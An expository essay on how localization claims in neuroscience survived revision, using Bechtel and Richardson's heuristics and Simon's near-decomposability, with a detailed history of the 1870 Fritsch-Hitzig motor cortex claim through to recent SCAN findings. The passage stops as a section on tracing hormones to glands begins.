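# Localization claims in biology and neuroscience that largely survived revision, and what they suggest for neural networks

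## What is a localization claim, and when has one survived revision?

A localization claim states that a given part of a system carries out a given function, such as "the pancreas secretes insulin" or "this strip of the brain's surface controls movement". Biologists and neuroscientists have made such claims for more than two centuries, and researchers who study trained artificial neural networks now make them about groups of a network's components. A number of the claims in biology and neuroscience have lasted for a century or so, though seldom in the words of the people who first made them. Others have not lasted, including those of the anatomist Franz Joseph Gall, who around 1800 assigned 27 mental faculties to separate patches of the brain and judged their strength from the shape of the skull. His followers called this phrenology, and critics still bring it up when somebody proposes a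 new "centre" for something. To judge how well a claim has lasted, we need to be careful about what it originally asserted.

### Decomposition, direct localization and complex localization

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Discovering Complexity* (1993), in which the philosophers of science William Bechtel and Robert Richardson studied how life scientists arrive at mechanisms, with cases from cell biology, neuroscience and genetics. Decomposition is their term for distinguishing the components of a system. Structural decomposition divides the system into parts, which an anatomist can do on dead tissue without knowing what the parts do. Functional decomposition divides the system's activity into operations, which a psychologist can do without ever seeing a brain. Localization, as Petri Ylikoski explains in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, is the hypothesis that a certain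 component part is responsible for a certain component operation.

The goal of localization is to describe a mechanism. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, in *Explanation* (2005), define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function by virtue of its parts, their operations and their organization. Their example is the heart, whose chambers contract and relax while its valves stop blood from flowing backwards. The heart pumps only because these operations happen in the right places and at the right times.

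Direct localization assigns a whole capacity to one part of a system. Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, gives the example of Paul Broca, who in 1861 attributed articulate speech to an area in the frontal cortex. Complex localization divides the capacity into operations and assigns these to different, interacting parts. Carl Wernicke did this for language in 1874, when he distinguished several language tasks and placed them in different areas. Then investigators often discover feedback between the parts, and Bechtel and Richardson call a model that includes this feedback an integrated system.

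Even a correct direct localization explains rather little, because it identifies what produces the effect but not how. The investigator still has to answer the original question, now about a smaller part of the system. Ylikoski even argues that a failed direct localization can be more informative than a successful one. A complex localization requires that investigators can study the components separately and make sense of what each one does in isolation. Ylikoski says that it does not require a part to be one continuous region or to serve only one function, or the processing to run in a straight line from input to output.

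### Near-decomposability

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon worked out when a system meets that last condition. He calls a system nearly decomposable when the interactions between its subsystems are weak, but not negligible, compared with the interactions inside them. His example is a building with perfect insulation on the outside, good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after several hours the cubicles within any one room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

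The mathematics is short. Let rᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference between them. This number is zero if the cubicles share no wall, large if only a partition separates them, and small if the wall of a room does. If one lists the cubicles room by room, the large numbers in the matrix fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and everything outside the blocks stays below some small bound ε. A system with such a matrix has two properties:

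- In the short run, each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others.
- In the long run, each subsystem depends on the others only in an aggregate way.

Once temperatures have evened out among the cubicles in each room, one thermometer per room is enough to describe how the building's temperatures will change. Near-decomposability is a matter of degree, because the bound ε has no natural value and fewer systems qualify the smaller an investigator sets it.

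The oldest test of a localization claim is ablation, which means removing or disabling a part and seeing what the system can no longer do. Inferring the part's function from that loss assumes that everything else carries on roughly as before. This is about right in a nearly decomposable system, at least for a while. But if every part depends in detail on every other, ablation produces a differently organized system, and its failings are poor evidence of what the missing part did.

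Simon had a reason to expect living things to qualify. He imagines two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who each build watches of about a thousand parts, with a one in a hundred chance of interruption at every step. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down. Hora first builds stable units of about ten parts, then combines them. Hora completes nine out of ten of his assemblies, while Tempus completes 44 in a million, and Simon estimates that Tempus takes about four thousand times as long per watch. Simon uses the example to argue that evolution can reach complex forms far faster if stable intermediate forms exist, though he does not want the four-thousandfold figure taken seriously as biology.

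Bechtel later doubted that this describes brains. In the chapter *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains*, he objects that evolution seldom assembles independent components. More often, it duplicates an existing part, and the copies then specialize. The visual system has as many projections running backwards through its supposed processing stages as forwards, and even more running sideways. He thinks a "small-world" network is a better model. Such a network has a high clustering coefficient (the share of possible connections among a unit's neighbours that exist) and a short characteristic path length (the average number of connections on the shortest route between two units). Simon's systems resemble a regular lattice, which has high clustering but long paths. In a small-world network, specialized regions form, but activity elsewhere constantly modulates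 what they do. Bechtel still thinks neuroscientists should localize operations in regions, but he gives up the idea that a region performs the same operation whatever its neighbours are doing.

Silberstein and Chemero draw a harsher conclusion in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* (2013). They argue that systems neuroscience already contains explanations that violate both localization and decomposition. A follow-up with "2.0" added to the same title attributes this to the influence of context and global constraints on the parts. *Getting over Atomism* replies to this style of argument by criticizing the step from "the parts are context-sensitive and interact dynamically" to "functional decomposition fails". The reply seems right about individual localization claims. A system can be too entangled for anyone to list all its parts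 and their operations, and still contain one part whose removal reliably abolishes one ability. Whether that holds for a given part has to be determined case by case.

### Why localization is a heuristic

Bechtel and Richardson treat decomposition and localization as heuristics, working strategies that investigators adopt before knowing whether they suit the system. In Ylikoski's summary, a heuristic is efficient, systematically biased and fallible.

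Another of Simon's examples shows where the efficiency comes from. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, and a thief who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the thief can solve the dials one at a time, in an average of about five hundred attempts.

The whole saving depends on the assumption that each dial is right or wrong independently of the others, and this assumption is also the source of the bias. If the dials clicked only in certain combinations, the thief would still hear clicks, but he would credit each one to the dial under his fingers and be wrong in the same way every time. Likewise, an investigator who looks for parts with separate jobs will tend to describe whatever turns up as a part with a separate job. The method is also fallible,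 since it may give no result or a wrong one.

It makes sense to start with a crude claim, even one that will probably need correcting, because it is easier to learn from. When a simple hypothesis fails, the investigator can usually see what was wrong with it, whereas a complicated one can fail in many ways at once. Bechtel and McCauley (1999), in *Heuristic Identity Theory (or Back to the Future)*, say that scientists propose early on that a psychological process is identical with a brain process, use that premise to guide research, and revise both descriptions as results come in. If localization works this way, revision is normal and is not in itself evidence that a claim failed. To judge whether the claim survived, one has to look at which part of it researchers changed.

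### The anatomy of a claim

Any localization claim has four parts, though the people who make it often leave one or two unstated.

The *function* is what the part supposedly does, and it is easy to get wrong. Bechtel discusses James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. As the flywheel turns faster, a pair of arms swings outwards and a linkage closes the steam valve. An engineer programming a computer to do the same job would probably include a step that compares the actual speed with the desired speed. No part of Watt's device does that. Someone looking for the "comparer" might well point to the arms, and would then have found an important component but misdescribed its function.

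The *location* is the part itself, with whatever boundaries the claimant draws around it.

The *relation* is the connection the claim asserts between part and function, and claimants tend to be vague about it. At least four relations are possible, and they are logically separate:

- The part is necessary if the function fails without it.
- It is sufficient if activating or supplying it brings the function about, given an otherwise normal system.
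- It is specific if it does this and little else.
- It is exclusive if no other part does it.

Ablation tests necessity and stimulation tests sufficiency. Testing specificity requires checking what else goes wrong after damage. Testing exclusivity requires examining the rest of the system, which takes a lot of work, and researchers who made early localization claims rarely did it.

The *scope* is the range of species, individuals and conditions over which the claim should hold.

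An invented example shows how these differ. Suppose a biologist reports that cluster K, a group of forty nerve cells in a pond snail, makes the animal withdraw into its shell when touched. Snails without K stay out when touched, and stimulating K makes snails withdraw even when nothing touches them. She concludes that K is necessary and sufficient for withdrawal from touch in pond snails. Each row below describes a different thing that could happen next.

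| Later finding | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ten rearmost cells of K matter | Location: a smaller cluster | Function, relation, scope |
| Stimulating K has no effect in snails that lack another cluster, M | Relation: K is necessary but not sufficient by itself | Function, location, scope |
| In very cold water, snails without K withdraw anyway | Scope: warm water only | Function, location, relation |
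| K registers pressure, and cells elsewhere issue the command to withdraw | Function: sensing, not commanding | Location, relation, scope |

A hostile reviewer could describe any of the four findings as refuting the K theory, though each leaves three quarters of it intact.

### Four grades of survival

Four grades are enough to classify what happens to claims that last. The grades are a labeling convention and are not part of Bechtel and Richardson's scheme.

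A claim is *intact* if its function, location, relation and scope all hold as first stated. Later work may have added detail, such as the chemistry of what K's cells release, but has not contradicted any part of the claim. A claim that nobody has tried to refute since it appeared is untested, so a claim counts as intact only if the original tests have been repeated and, more importantly, if it has been supported by methods that the claimant did not have and that could have contradicted it.

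A *narrowed* claim keeps its function and its place but asserts less. It may cover a smaller region, a weaker relation, or fewer species and conditions. The first three rows of the table are narrowed claims. Classifying a claim this way requires both documented exceptions and good results within the new limits. Exceptions alone count against the claim without showing that a narrower version holds.

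A claim is *absorbed into a larger mechanism* when the part turns out to contribute one operation to a capacity that belongs to several parts together. Bechtel and McCauley describe how this happened with vision. In the late nineteenth century most researchers identified the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, as the place where the cortex processes vision, because the optic pathway leads there and damage there disturbs sight. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in V1, the primary visual area of that lobe, and found that they respond to bars at particular orientations, which is only an early step in seeing. Over roughly the next decade other researchers found cells elsewhere that respond to wavelength, direction of motion and shape. By 1991 a well-known map of the macaque brain showed 32 visual regions with roughly 300 sets of connections between them.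 V1 was no longer thought to handle all of vision, only one stage of it, but it was still a visual area, and the old observations about damage still made sense. The three things to look for in such a case are other parts that contribute to the capacity, a description of what the original part does for them, and an explanation of the original results in the new terms.

One claim from the same history did not survive in any grade. David Ferrier, a leading experimenter of the 1870s, argued from lesions and stimulation in monkeys that the seat of vision was the angular gyrus, in the parietal lobe. Later discoveries about the parietal lobe did not vindicate his claim, because he had proposed the angular gyrus in place of the occipital lobe.

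The last grade is *kept in name only*. Researchers still use the old term, but it now refers to a different function or a different part, and the predictions that made the original claim worth testing no longer hold. To check, one can read the original claim with its original meanings and work out what an experimenter should observe if it were true. If those predictions are all wrong and textbooks still use the term, the claim belongs here. This can happen because investigators sometimes redefine what they set out to explain. Ylikoski quotes a suggestion by the philosopher Robert Cummins and his colleagues that "the visual system" may be a collection of more or less independent systems, most of which do not help to build a conscious picture of the world. Even if they are right, researchers will probably keep using the phrase.

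The borders between these grades are not sharp. The fourth row of the snail table counts as absorption if K's pressure signal turns out to be one operation in a withdrawal mechanism, but if the biologist's whole point was that K gives the command, it comes close to survival in name only. Claims can also move between grades as work continues. "Largely survived" covers claims that stayed intact, were narrowed or were absorbed, and a critic may object that a claim that can be weakened this far without failing was never at much risk of failing.

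### A judgement made with hindsight

A grade reflects the evidence available when it is given. In his 1958 Nobel lecture, George Beadle remarked that about fifty years passed between the physician Archibald Garrod's proposal about alkaptonuria, an inherited disease, and anything like its full verification, which included showing that patients' livers lack a particular enzyme. Anyone grading Garrod's idea after twenty years would have had to call it unproven, and today's grades may look just as premature in 2050.

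Cases chosen because they lasted also cannot show how often localization works. They can show what such claims were like when they were new, especially when compared with some failures. Wright, Colombo and Beard (2017) examined the history of research on reward in the brain and concluded that it does not support Bechtel and McCauley's account of how identity claims work, and that other case studies previously offered in favour of that account also fail on closer inspection. Simon raised the more general worry that complex systems without a hierarchy of parts may to a large extent escape human understanding. The world may therefore look decomposable partly because investigators cannot see the portions that are not.

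With that caution, four claims have a good record. In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig applied mild electrical stimulation to the cortex of dogs and localized the control of muscle contractions to one region. Physiologists traced particular hormones, chemical messengers that travel in the blood, to the glands that secrete them. Biochemists came to believe that each reaction in a living cell has its own enzyme, although by Beadle's account nobody had crystallized an enzyme and convincingly shown it to be pure protein until 1926. Beadle and Edward Tatum's 1941 experiments on mutants of the mould *Neurospora crassa* became the standard support for the hypothesis that each gene is responsible for one enzyme, though Strauss (2016), in *Biochemical Genetics and Molecular Biology*, thinks this usual summary misses the main value of the work.

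## What remains of the 1870 claim that the cortex has a motor area?

When the Berlin physicians Fritsch and Hitzig published their 1870 paper, nearly every physiologist believed that artificially stimulating the cerebral hemispheres had no effect. Experimenters had cut the hemispheres, burned them with acid and passed currents through them, and no muscle had moved. Pierre Flourens, the most admired of these experimenters, also believed that the hemispheres worked as a whole. When he sliced them away bit by bit, the animal's perception and will faded evenly whichever end he started from, and returned within days if he stopped in time. The historian Robert Young, in *Mind, Brain and Adaptation in the Nineteenth Century*, credits the 1870 paper with overthrowing three beliefs that had stood since Flourens: that the cortex is inexcitable, that it plays no part in the mechanism of movement, and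 that it has no localized functions.

### The experiments on dogs

Hitzig had noticed that an electric current through a person's head could make the eyes move, and he wanted to know whether the cortex or some deeper part of the brain was responding. After an encouraging result in a rabbit, he and Fritsch began a long series of experiments on dogs. Hitzig reprinted their full report in *Untersuchungen über das Gehirn* (1874).

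They opened the skull, cut away the dura (the brain's tough outer membrane) and touched the surface with two fine platinum wires that ended in tiny knobs, usually 2 to 3 millimetres apart. A ten-cell battery supplied the current, and a side circuit weakened it until someone touching the wires to his tongue could barely feel it. In most trials the experimenters simply closed the circuit, which produced one short twitch.

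With currents this weak, touching certain small spots moved a few muscles on the opposite side of the body. Fritsch and Hitzig called these spots "centres" for short and listed five: one for the neck, two for different movements of the foreleg, one for the hind leg and one for the face. The neck centre did not work in every dog. The muscles of the back, tail and belly often contracted when the wires touched places between the centres, but the experimenters could not find a spot that moved only those muscles. Stronger currents also moved other muscles, including some on the same side as the stimulation. Behind the face centre, even the full force of the battery produced no movement.

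The positions were so constant that the pair repeatedly drilled a single hole in an unopened skull and found the centre they wanted in the middle of it. In another test they put the positive wire on the spot that extends the foreleg and the negative wire on the spot that flexes it. Only the positive wire had any effect at these strengths, so each reversal of the current switched the leg between extension and flexion while the wires stayed in place. Current leaking to some distant part of the brain would not easily explain this.

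The objection Fritsch and Hitzig most expected was that current had leaked from the cortex to deeper parts of the brain, and they tested for this directly. They pushed needles, insulated except at the head and tip, into the rear of the brain. Nothing happened until the tips reached the brainstem's main fibre bundles, several centimetres down. Then the dog leapt violently and its whole body shook. They also had to rule out reflexes triggered from the dura, which is sensitive to pain. Touching the dura made dogs throw back their heads and whine, whereas during stimulation of the cortex even unanaesthetised dogs often lay indifferently while one leg moved.

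Finally, Fritsch and Hitzig located the centre for the right forepaw by stimulation in two dogs and removed a piece of cortex there, the size of a small lentil in one dog and slightly larger in the other. Neither dog lost any movement completely, but both put the paw down in the wrong place, slipped on it, and sometimes stood on the back of it without seeming to notice. One dog still had the problem 28 days later, long after the wound had healed. If somebody folded its left forepaw under its body, the dog pulled it back at once, but it left the right one there until it had some reason to walk, and then ran off almost normally. Fritsch and Hitzig found no loss of feeling in the skin, and concluded that the dogs had an imperfect awareness of what the limb was doing. They wrote that they would have liked more cases before publishing.

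### What they showed and what they inferred

The two men distinguished what they had established from what they thought likely. They were certain that structures in the brain respond to artificial stimulation with visible movement, and that nearly half of the nervous mass of the hemispheres is directly connected with muscular movement, while another part is not.

Fritsch and Hitzig left open whether the current acted on nerve cells or only on the fibres between them. They also declined to claim that the will to move arises in the centres they found, which might only be collecting places where the brain arranges movements that begin elsewhere. Their removal experiment supported this caution, because the dogs could still move the affected leg voluntarily after losing its centre.

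In the last sentence of their paper, Fritsch and Hitzig went much further. In the English translation that Young quotes, they wrote that "certainly some psychological functions and perhaps all of them" need circumscribed centres of the cortex to enter matter or to originate from it. Young attributes the odd wording to their belief that the brain is the material instrument of an immaterial soul. The experiments had no bearing on that belief, and they gave little support for extending the claim from leg muscles to mental functions in general, because they had not tested a dog's memory or decisions.

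Readers suspected a return to phrenology, and by 1874 Hitzig was denying it. He wrote that at the weakest effective current, only the spot under his pinhead-sized electrode responds. But it would be absurd to call that spot the centre, because with an electrode the size of one nerve cell, the same reasoning would make that single cell the centre. He proposed instead that many small fields of cortex work together in groups, and that an undamaged movement centre could still fail if an injury cut it off from the others. Hitzig was describing what Bechtel and Richardson call complex localization less than five years after the first experiments.

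### Twitches or movements?

Ferrier took up the work in 1873, inspired by the Berlin paper and by the English neurologist John Hughlings Jackson. Jackson had watched epileptic fits begin with a spasm in one part of the body and spread to the neighbouring parts, and he inferred that local over-excitation of the cortex caused them. Young finds no evidence that Jackson's ideas influenced Fritsch and Hitzig, so bedside observation and animal experiment apparently led to the same region separately. After longer trains of electrical pulses, two of the Berlin dogs also had epileptic fits like those Jackson had seen, which began in the muscles the experimenters had just stimulated and then spread to the whole body.

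Ferrier preferred alternating current and applied it for longer, and the resulting movements looked much more like behaviour. His map of the monkey's brain shows a point where stimulation advances the opposite hind leg as in walking. He thought the single twitches produced by a battery lacked the purposeful combination of muscles, which was all that interested him about the response. Hitzig considered Ferrier's method thoroughly faulty and wrote a long chapter on the discrepancies between their results, including effects that Ferrier had obtained in parts of the brain where Hitzig found none.

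Hitzig and Ferrier disagreed about both location and function. Hitzig had the better argument about location, because a strong or prolonged current spreads, which makes the response weaker evidence about the spot under the electrode. Ferrier had a point about function, since a stimulus that lasts a fraction of a second can hardly bring out an action that takes longer to unfold. Neither man could record what the cortex does when an animal moves on its own, so they could not settle the question of function.

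Other critics accepted the movements but disputed their cause, according to a nineteenth-century meeting report titled *New York Academy of Medicine*. Moritz Schiff, a physiologist in Florence, thought the current excited sensory fibres and that the movement was a reflex. Two French experimenters, Carville and Duret, showed that current spreads through the brain. Hitzig replied that he had assumed so from the start. The most awkward objection came from Bochefontaine, whose results appear in an 1883 notice, *Localization of Functions in the Cerebral Cortex*. He reported that an excitable point in a dog's cortex could stop responding after half an hour or so, while a previously unresponsive point began to produce the same movement.

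### A dog and a monkey in London

*A robust role for motor cortex* (Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known confrontation, at the International Medical Congress in London in August 1881. Friedrich Goltz of Strasbourg argued that removing part of the cortex could not completely paralyse any muscle, whichever part was removed. He showed a dog that walked about and avoided obstacles despite large injuries to its cortex, though it ignored a cracking whip and tobacco smoke in its face. Ferrier showed a monkey that was paralysed on one side of its body, much like a human stroke patient, after he had removed the motor cortex on the opposite side.

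After the demonstration, the organizers had both animals killed and examined the brains. The injury in Ferrier's animal was where he had said it was, and the injury in Goltz's was smaller than expected. Most of those present thought Ferrier had won.

Ferrier had certainly won the argument about monkeys, but he had warned the meeting against generalizing from dogs to other orders of animals, and the warning also applies to generalizing from monkeys to dogs. Charles Sherrington, then at the start of his career as a physiologist, traced the degenerated fibres of the corticospinal tract, which runs from the cortex to the spinal cord, in some of Goltz's dogs. Even with nearly all of these fibres gone on both sides, the dogs ran, leapt and turned with ease, and Sherrington noticed only a clumsiness in fine movements. This is close to what Fritsch and Hitzig had described in their own two dogs.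 Goltz's animal was therefore evidence against the view that the motor cortex produces all voluntary movement, which Fritsch and Hitzig had expressly declined to claim in 1870.

The species also differ anatomically. Lopes and colleagues point out that in monkeys and humans some corticospinal fibres end directly on the nerve cells that drive the hand muscles, whereas in cats and rats they mostly end on intermediate cells.

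### Recovery and the human map

Sherrington next worked on apes with Albert Grünbaum (later Leyton). Their stimulation experiments showed that the motor area was much smaller than previously thought. In 1905 the German anatomist Paul Flechsig accepted, because of their work, that the excitable points in the highest apes all lie in one fold of cortex, the precentral gyrus, and that the human points lie there and just in front of it (*Paul Flechsig's system of myelogenetic cortical localization*). Until then some researchers had assigned movement and bodily sensation to a single combined region.

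The points turned out to be unstable. Leyton and Sherrington found that the response to stimulation depended on what they had stimulated shortly before, and that stimulating a spot that usually bent a joint could temporarily straighten it instead. Hitzig had already seen a mild version of this. Each closing of the circuit made the cortex less responsive to the same electrode and more responsive to the other. These findings make Bochefontaine's observation look less eccentric. But a point whose effect varies with recent stimulation still has a usual effect, and the order of the body parts along the gyrus did not change.

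When Leyton and Sherrington removed the whole arm area on one side, the animal lost control of the arm, then regained most of its skills, including climbing and peeling a banana. They looked for the part of the brain that had taken over but never found it. Stimulating the cortex around the injury did not move the recovered arm, and neither did stimulating the opposite hemisphere. Removing those areas too did not make the arm worse.

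Glees and Cole later made smaller removals in monkeys that had learned to open puzzle boxes. In their animals the surrounding cortex did move the affected fingers, and removing it brought the weakness back. Lopes and colleagues suggest that the results differed because Sherrington's larger removals probably destroyed the entire corticospinal pathway for the limb. Lawrence and Kuypers cut the corticospinal tract on both sides in monkeys. The animals could no longer use finger and thumb to pinch food out of a small hole, and scooped at it with the whole hand instead. They were also rather slow, but most of their other movements survived.

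In humans the losses are more severe and often permanent, so results from animals can't be assumed to apply. But surgeons could stimulate the human cortex directly. Robert Bartholow did so in 1874 in a patient whose cancer had exposed the brain, and muscles on the opposite side of the body contracted, according to *Understanding Variable Motor Responses to Direct Electrical Stimulation* (2021). From the 1930s the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, at first with Edwin Boldrey, stimulated the cortex systematically while operating on conscious patients. They combined the results into a map that runs down the precentral gyrus from foot to hand to face. Penfield's "homunculus", a drawing of a distorted little man stretched along the cortex, made the map famous.

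Penfield's drawing of the motor area is neater than the data behind it. Gordon, Chauvin and colleagues (2023), in *A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex*, note that only about half of the stimulated sites produced movement and that the areas for different body parts overlapped substantially. Penfield himself called the figure "an aid to memory" and said it could not be accurate. Unlike Fritsch and Hitzig's dogs, his patients could also describe what they felt. Some felt an urge to move while they knew they were lying still, and others moved and denied it. These reports fit Fritsch and Hitzig's suspicion that the decision to move a limb may arise somewhere other than the spot that moves it when stimulated.

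The map can also change over an animal's life. *Recovery after brain injury* (2013) describes how the finger area in squirrel monkeys expanded after training on a task that required new finger skills, but not when the monkeys merely grasped food from a large well.

### What does the activity encode?

In the 1960s Edward Evarts began recording from single cells in the motor cortex while monkeys made learned movements, which let researchers study the region without stimulating it artificially. Evarts varied the load against which the monkey moved its wrist, so that the force and direction of the movement changed independently. He found that the activity of many cells changed with the force.

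Apostolos Georgopoulos and his colleagues came to a different view in the 1980s. They trained monkeys to reach in various directions and found that a typical cell fires fastest for one preferred direction and more slowly the further the reach departs from it. If *bᵢ* is the average firing rate of cell *i*, *kᵢ* the strength of its tuning, and *θᵢ* the angle between the reach and its preferred direction, then its rate is roughly

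*rᵢ* = *bᵢ* + *kᵢ* cos *θᵢ*

One such cell cannot identify the direction, because reaches on either side of its preferred direction give the same rate. So Georgopoulos let every cell vote. Let **c**ᵢ be an arrow of length one in the preferred direction of cell *i*. The population vector is the sum

**P** = Σ (*rᵢ* − *bᵢ*) **c**ᵢ

Four imaginary cells prefer right, up, left and down, each with an average rate of 20 spikes per second. During one reach they fire at 28, 26, 12 and 14, which differ from the average by +8, +6, −8 and −6. The cell that prefers left contributes −8 times an arrow to the left, which is the same as 8 to the right, so the horizontal total is 16. The same reasoning gives a vertical total of 12. The vector (16, 12) points about 37 degrees above the horizontal, and if *k* is 10 for every cell, a reach in that direction would produce exactly these rates.

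The calculation depends on the cells' preferred directions being evenly spread. If the sample contains two cells that prefer right, the horizontal total rises to 24 and the vector drops to about 27 degrees, even though the monkey's arm movement is the same.

A deeper objection is that an experimenter could read the direction of a reach from cells that only control muscles. Suppose each of the four cells simply drives a muscle that pulls right, up, left or down. To push the hand with 20 units of force at 37 degrees, the muscles can change their pull by +8, +6, −8 and −6 units, because pulling 8 units harder to the right and 8 units less to the left adds up to 16 units rightwards. The firing rates are the same as before, and so is the population vector. Emanuel Todorov built a model along these lines in 2000 to show how direct control of muscles could produce the apparent coding of direction.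 The population vector predicts movements well from recordings, but a successful prediction does not establish which quantity the cortex controls.

Graziano, Taylor and colleagues, in *The Cortical Control of Movement Revisited*, list hand velocity and joint angle as candidates alongside force and direction. Graziano (2006) later suggested that feedback from muscles and joints continually changes how cortical cells connect to muscles, in which case the cells could control almost any mixture of these quantities. This dispute does not challenge the location of the motor area. It concerns the kind of connection the area has with movement, which Fritsch and Hitzig did not specify when they claimed that the connection was immediate.

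### Half a second of current

The quarrel between Hitzig and Ferrier resurfaced in 2002, when Graziano, Taylor and Moore stimulated monkeys' precentral cortex for half a second at a time, roughly as long as a natural reach takes (*Complex Movements Evoked by Microstimulation of Precentral Cortex*). Earlier experimenters had often used pulses of around 50 milliseconds, according to Discover's *A Paradigm Shift for the Motor Cortex?*. With the longer stimulus, one site made the monkey close its hand as if gripping something, bring it to its mouth and open the mouth, whatever the arm's starting position. Other sites produced what looked like defensive postures or climbing.

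Graziano interprets the motor cortex as containing a map of useful actions as well as a map of the body, with the body map distorted and fragmented because the two share the same space. Hitzig's objection to Ferrier still applies, though. Half a second is long enough for activity to spread from the electrode to connected regions, which may contribute to the final posture. The experiment shows that the output from a small site can produce a coordinated action, but not that the site organizes the action by itself.

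### Rats that manage without it

Kawai and colleagues (2015) instead removed the motor cortex in rats. They trained rats to press a lever with a particular time interval between presses, and over many sessions each rat developed its own elaborate routine. Rats that lost the motor cortex after training could still perform the skill, but those that lost it before training could not learn it. The results suggested that the rat's motor cortex helps other parts of the brain learn a skill, which they can then perform without it.

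Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky looked for those other parts in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives signals from both the motor cortex and the thalamus. In *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum* (2022), they report silencing each input in trained rats. The rats performed as well as before without the input from the motor cortex, though they had needed it to learn the task. Silencing the input from the thalamus made them lose the learned routine and press the lever as any rat would, and they could not relearn the task.

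Another 2015 paper, *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement*, seems to contradict this. Researchers trained mice to reach for a food pellet and used light to switch off the cortex briefly. The mice needed the cortex to start the reach and to carry it out, including the parts that took no dexterity. The researchers suggested that the tasks explain the difference, since a mouse must place its paw exactly on a pellet while the lever task mainly requires good timing. They pointed to one unusual rat in Kawai's experiment, which pressed the lever with precise movements and got worse after losing its cortex. The methods also differ in that a rat with a permanent injury has days to adjust, unlike a mouse whose cortex is switched off in mid-reach.

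Lopes and colleagues found a deficit that does not depend on skill in the usual sense. Over repeated trials on an obstacle course, rats without a motor cortex did as well as other rats on most measures. But when the experimenters made the obstacles collapse unexpectedly underfoot, the rats without a motor cortex coped clearly worse. They propose that the motor cortex makes lower movement systems more robust by supplying rapid responses to surprises. That role is more modest than commanding all voluntary movement, and it would explain why rats without a motor cortex can seem unimpaired in a predictable laboratory. *Cortical circuit dynamics underlying motor skill learning*, a 2023 review, reaches the somewhat different conclusion that animals need the region for learning and dexterity but not for simple movements.

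### Gaps in the homunculus

The latest revision is to Penfield's map. Gordon and colleagues scanned seven adults at rest for unusually long periods, between 172 and 1,813 minutes each. They used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, to find places whose activity rises and falls together. The foot, hand and mouth areas were where Penfield had put them. But three regions between and below these areas were active in time with one another and with a network elsewhere in the brain that helps to plan and control actions. The pattern appeared in all seven people, in the average of 4,000 people from the UK Biobank, and in the average of 3,928 people from an American study of adolescents.

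Two of the seven then made 25 different movements during a further 244 minutes of scanning each. If the homunculus is correct, every movement should have a single peak of activity along the gyrus. If instead the hand is at the centre of a set of rings, with the wrist, elbow and shoulder further out, moving the shoulder should produce two peaks, one on each side of the hand. Two peaks fitted the data better for every movement except hand movement in one person. The three regions in between responded to many movements with little preference, and tensing the belly activated several of them at once. Unlike the foot, hand and mouth areas, these regions were also more active while participants prepared a movement than while they made it. Gordon and colleagues named these regions and their partners the somato-cognitive action network, or SCAN.

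The movement experiments involved only two people, and functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen rather than nerve signals. The connection pattern is much better supported than the function. Some other evidence comes from a recent surgical stimulation study. When Gordon and colleagues re-plotted its results, they found an area where stimulation had never produced movement in any patient, and it coincided with the middle of the three regions. Fritsch and Hitzig had difficulty with the muscles of the back, tail and belly, which contracted only when the wires touched places between the centres. This may be related, but a dog's cortex differs from a human's, so it may also be a coincidence.

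Later studies have mostly tried to establish what the network does. *Spatial and Functional Organization of the Somato-Cognitive Action Network* (Sadiq and Waugh, 2026), a preprint from August, separated the moment when healthy adults saw a cue from the moment when they moved. Activity in the network was 3.4 times greater during the cue. Sadiq and Waugh interpret this as preparation, which agrees with the 2023 result, but noticing and interpreting the cue may account for part of the difference.

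Epilepsy research has also led to these regions. *A generalized epilepsy network derived from brain abnormalities and deep brain stimulation* (2025) combined the locations of abnormalities in patients with generalized epilepsy to identify the brain network those locations share. The resulting map closely matched SCAN (spatial correlation 0.81) and lined up better with the three in-between regions than with the leg, hand and mouth areas. This overlap does not establish that seizures start there.

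### Grading the parts

Fritsch and Hitzig made several claims at once, and these have fared differently.

| Claim in 1870 | What later work did to it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical stimulation of the cortex can cause movement | Repeated in many mammals and in people; magnetic pulses through the intact skull have the same effect | Intact |
| Weak stimulation acts on the opposite side of the body | Confirmed by surgery, scanning and the anatomy of the crossed corticospinal tract | Intact |
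| Nearly half of the hemisphere is motor, and another part is not | In apes and humans the readily excitable area shrank to the precentral gyrus and its border | Narrowed |
| Muscle groups have separate centres in constant positions | The order of foot, hand and mouth holds; the areas overlap, change with training and have other regions between them | Narrowed |
| Removing a centre impairs the limb without paralysing it | Holds in dogs and rats; the loss is far worse in people | Narrowed |
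| The motor region has an immediate connection with movement | It works with the striatum, thalamus, brainstem and spinal cord, which can sustain many movements without it | Absorbed into a larger mechanism |
| Mental functions need circumscribed centres to enter matter | Scientists still localize mental functions, but no longer as points of contact with a soul | Kept in name only |

The fourth row is the most debatable. Fritsch and Hitzig described a few separate spots in the dog's cortex, with unresponsive cortex between them at low currents. Penfield later added the continuous body map, the homunculus. Gordon's 2023 results show gaps in the map and place the hand inside rings, so someone who takes the homunculus as the standard could say they refute the row's claim. But in showing gaps, Fritsch and Hitzig's crude map was nearer to the 2023 picture than the textbook drawing that replaced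 it.

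## How were hormones traced to particular glands?

Fritsch and Hitzig could remove a piece of a dog's cortex, but they could not put it back to see whether the paw recovered. Glands make this kind of test easier, because a testis or a piece of pancreas can survive elsewhere in the body, such as under the skin, as long as blood reaches it. If the gland works by releasing a chemical into the blood, injecting that chemical should also make up for the missing gland.

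Researchers on hormones came to rely on a procedure with four steps:

1. *Remove the gland* and record what goes wrong. The missing gland may be the cause, but so may shock, infection or the nerves that the surgeon cut on the way in.
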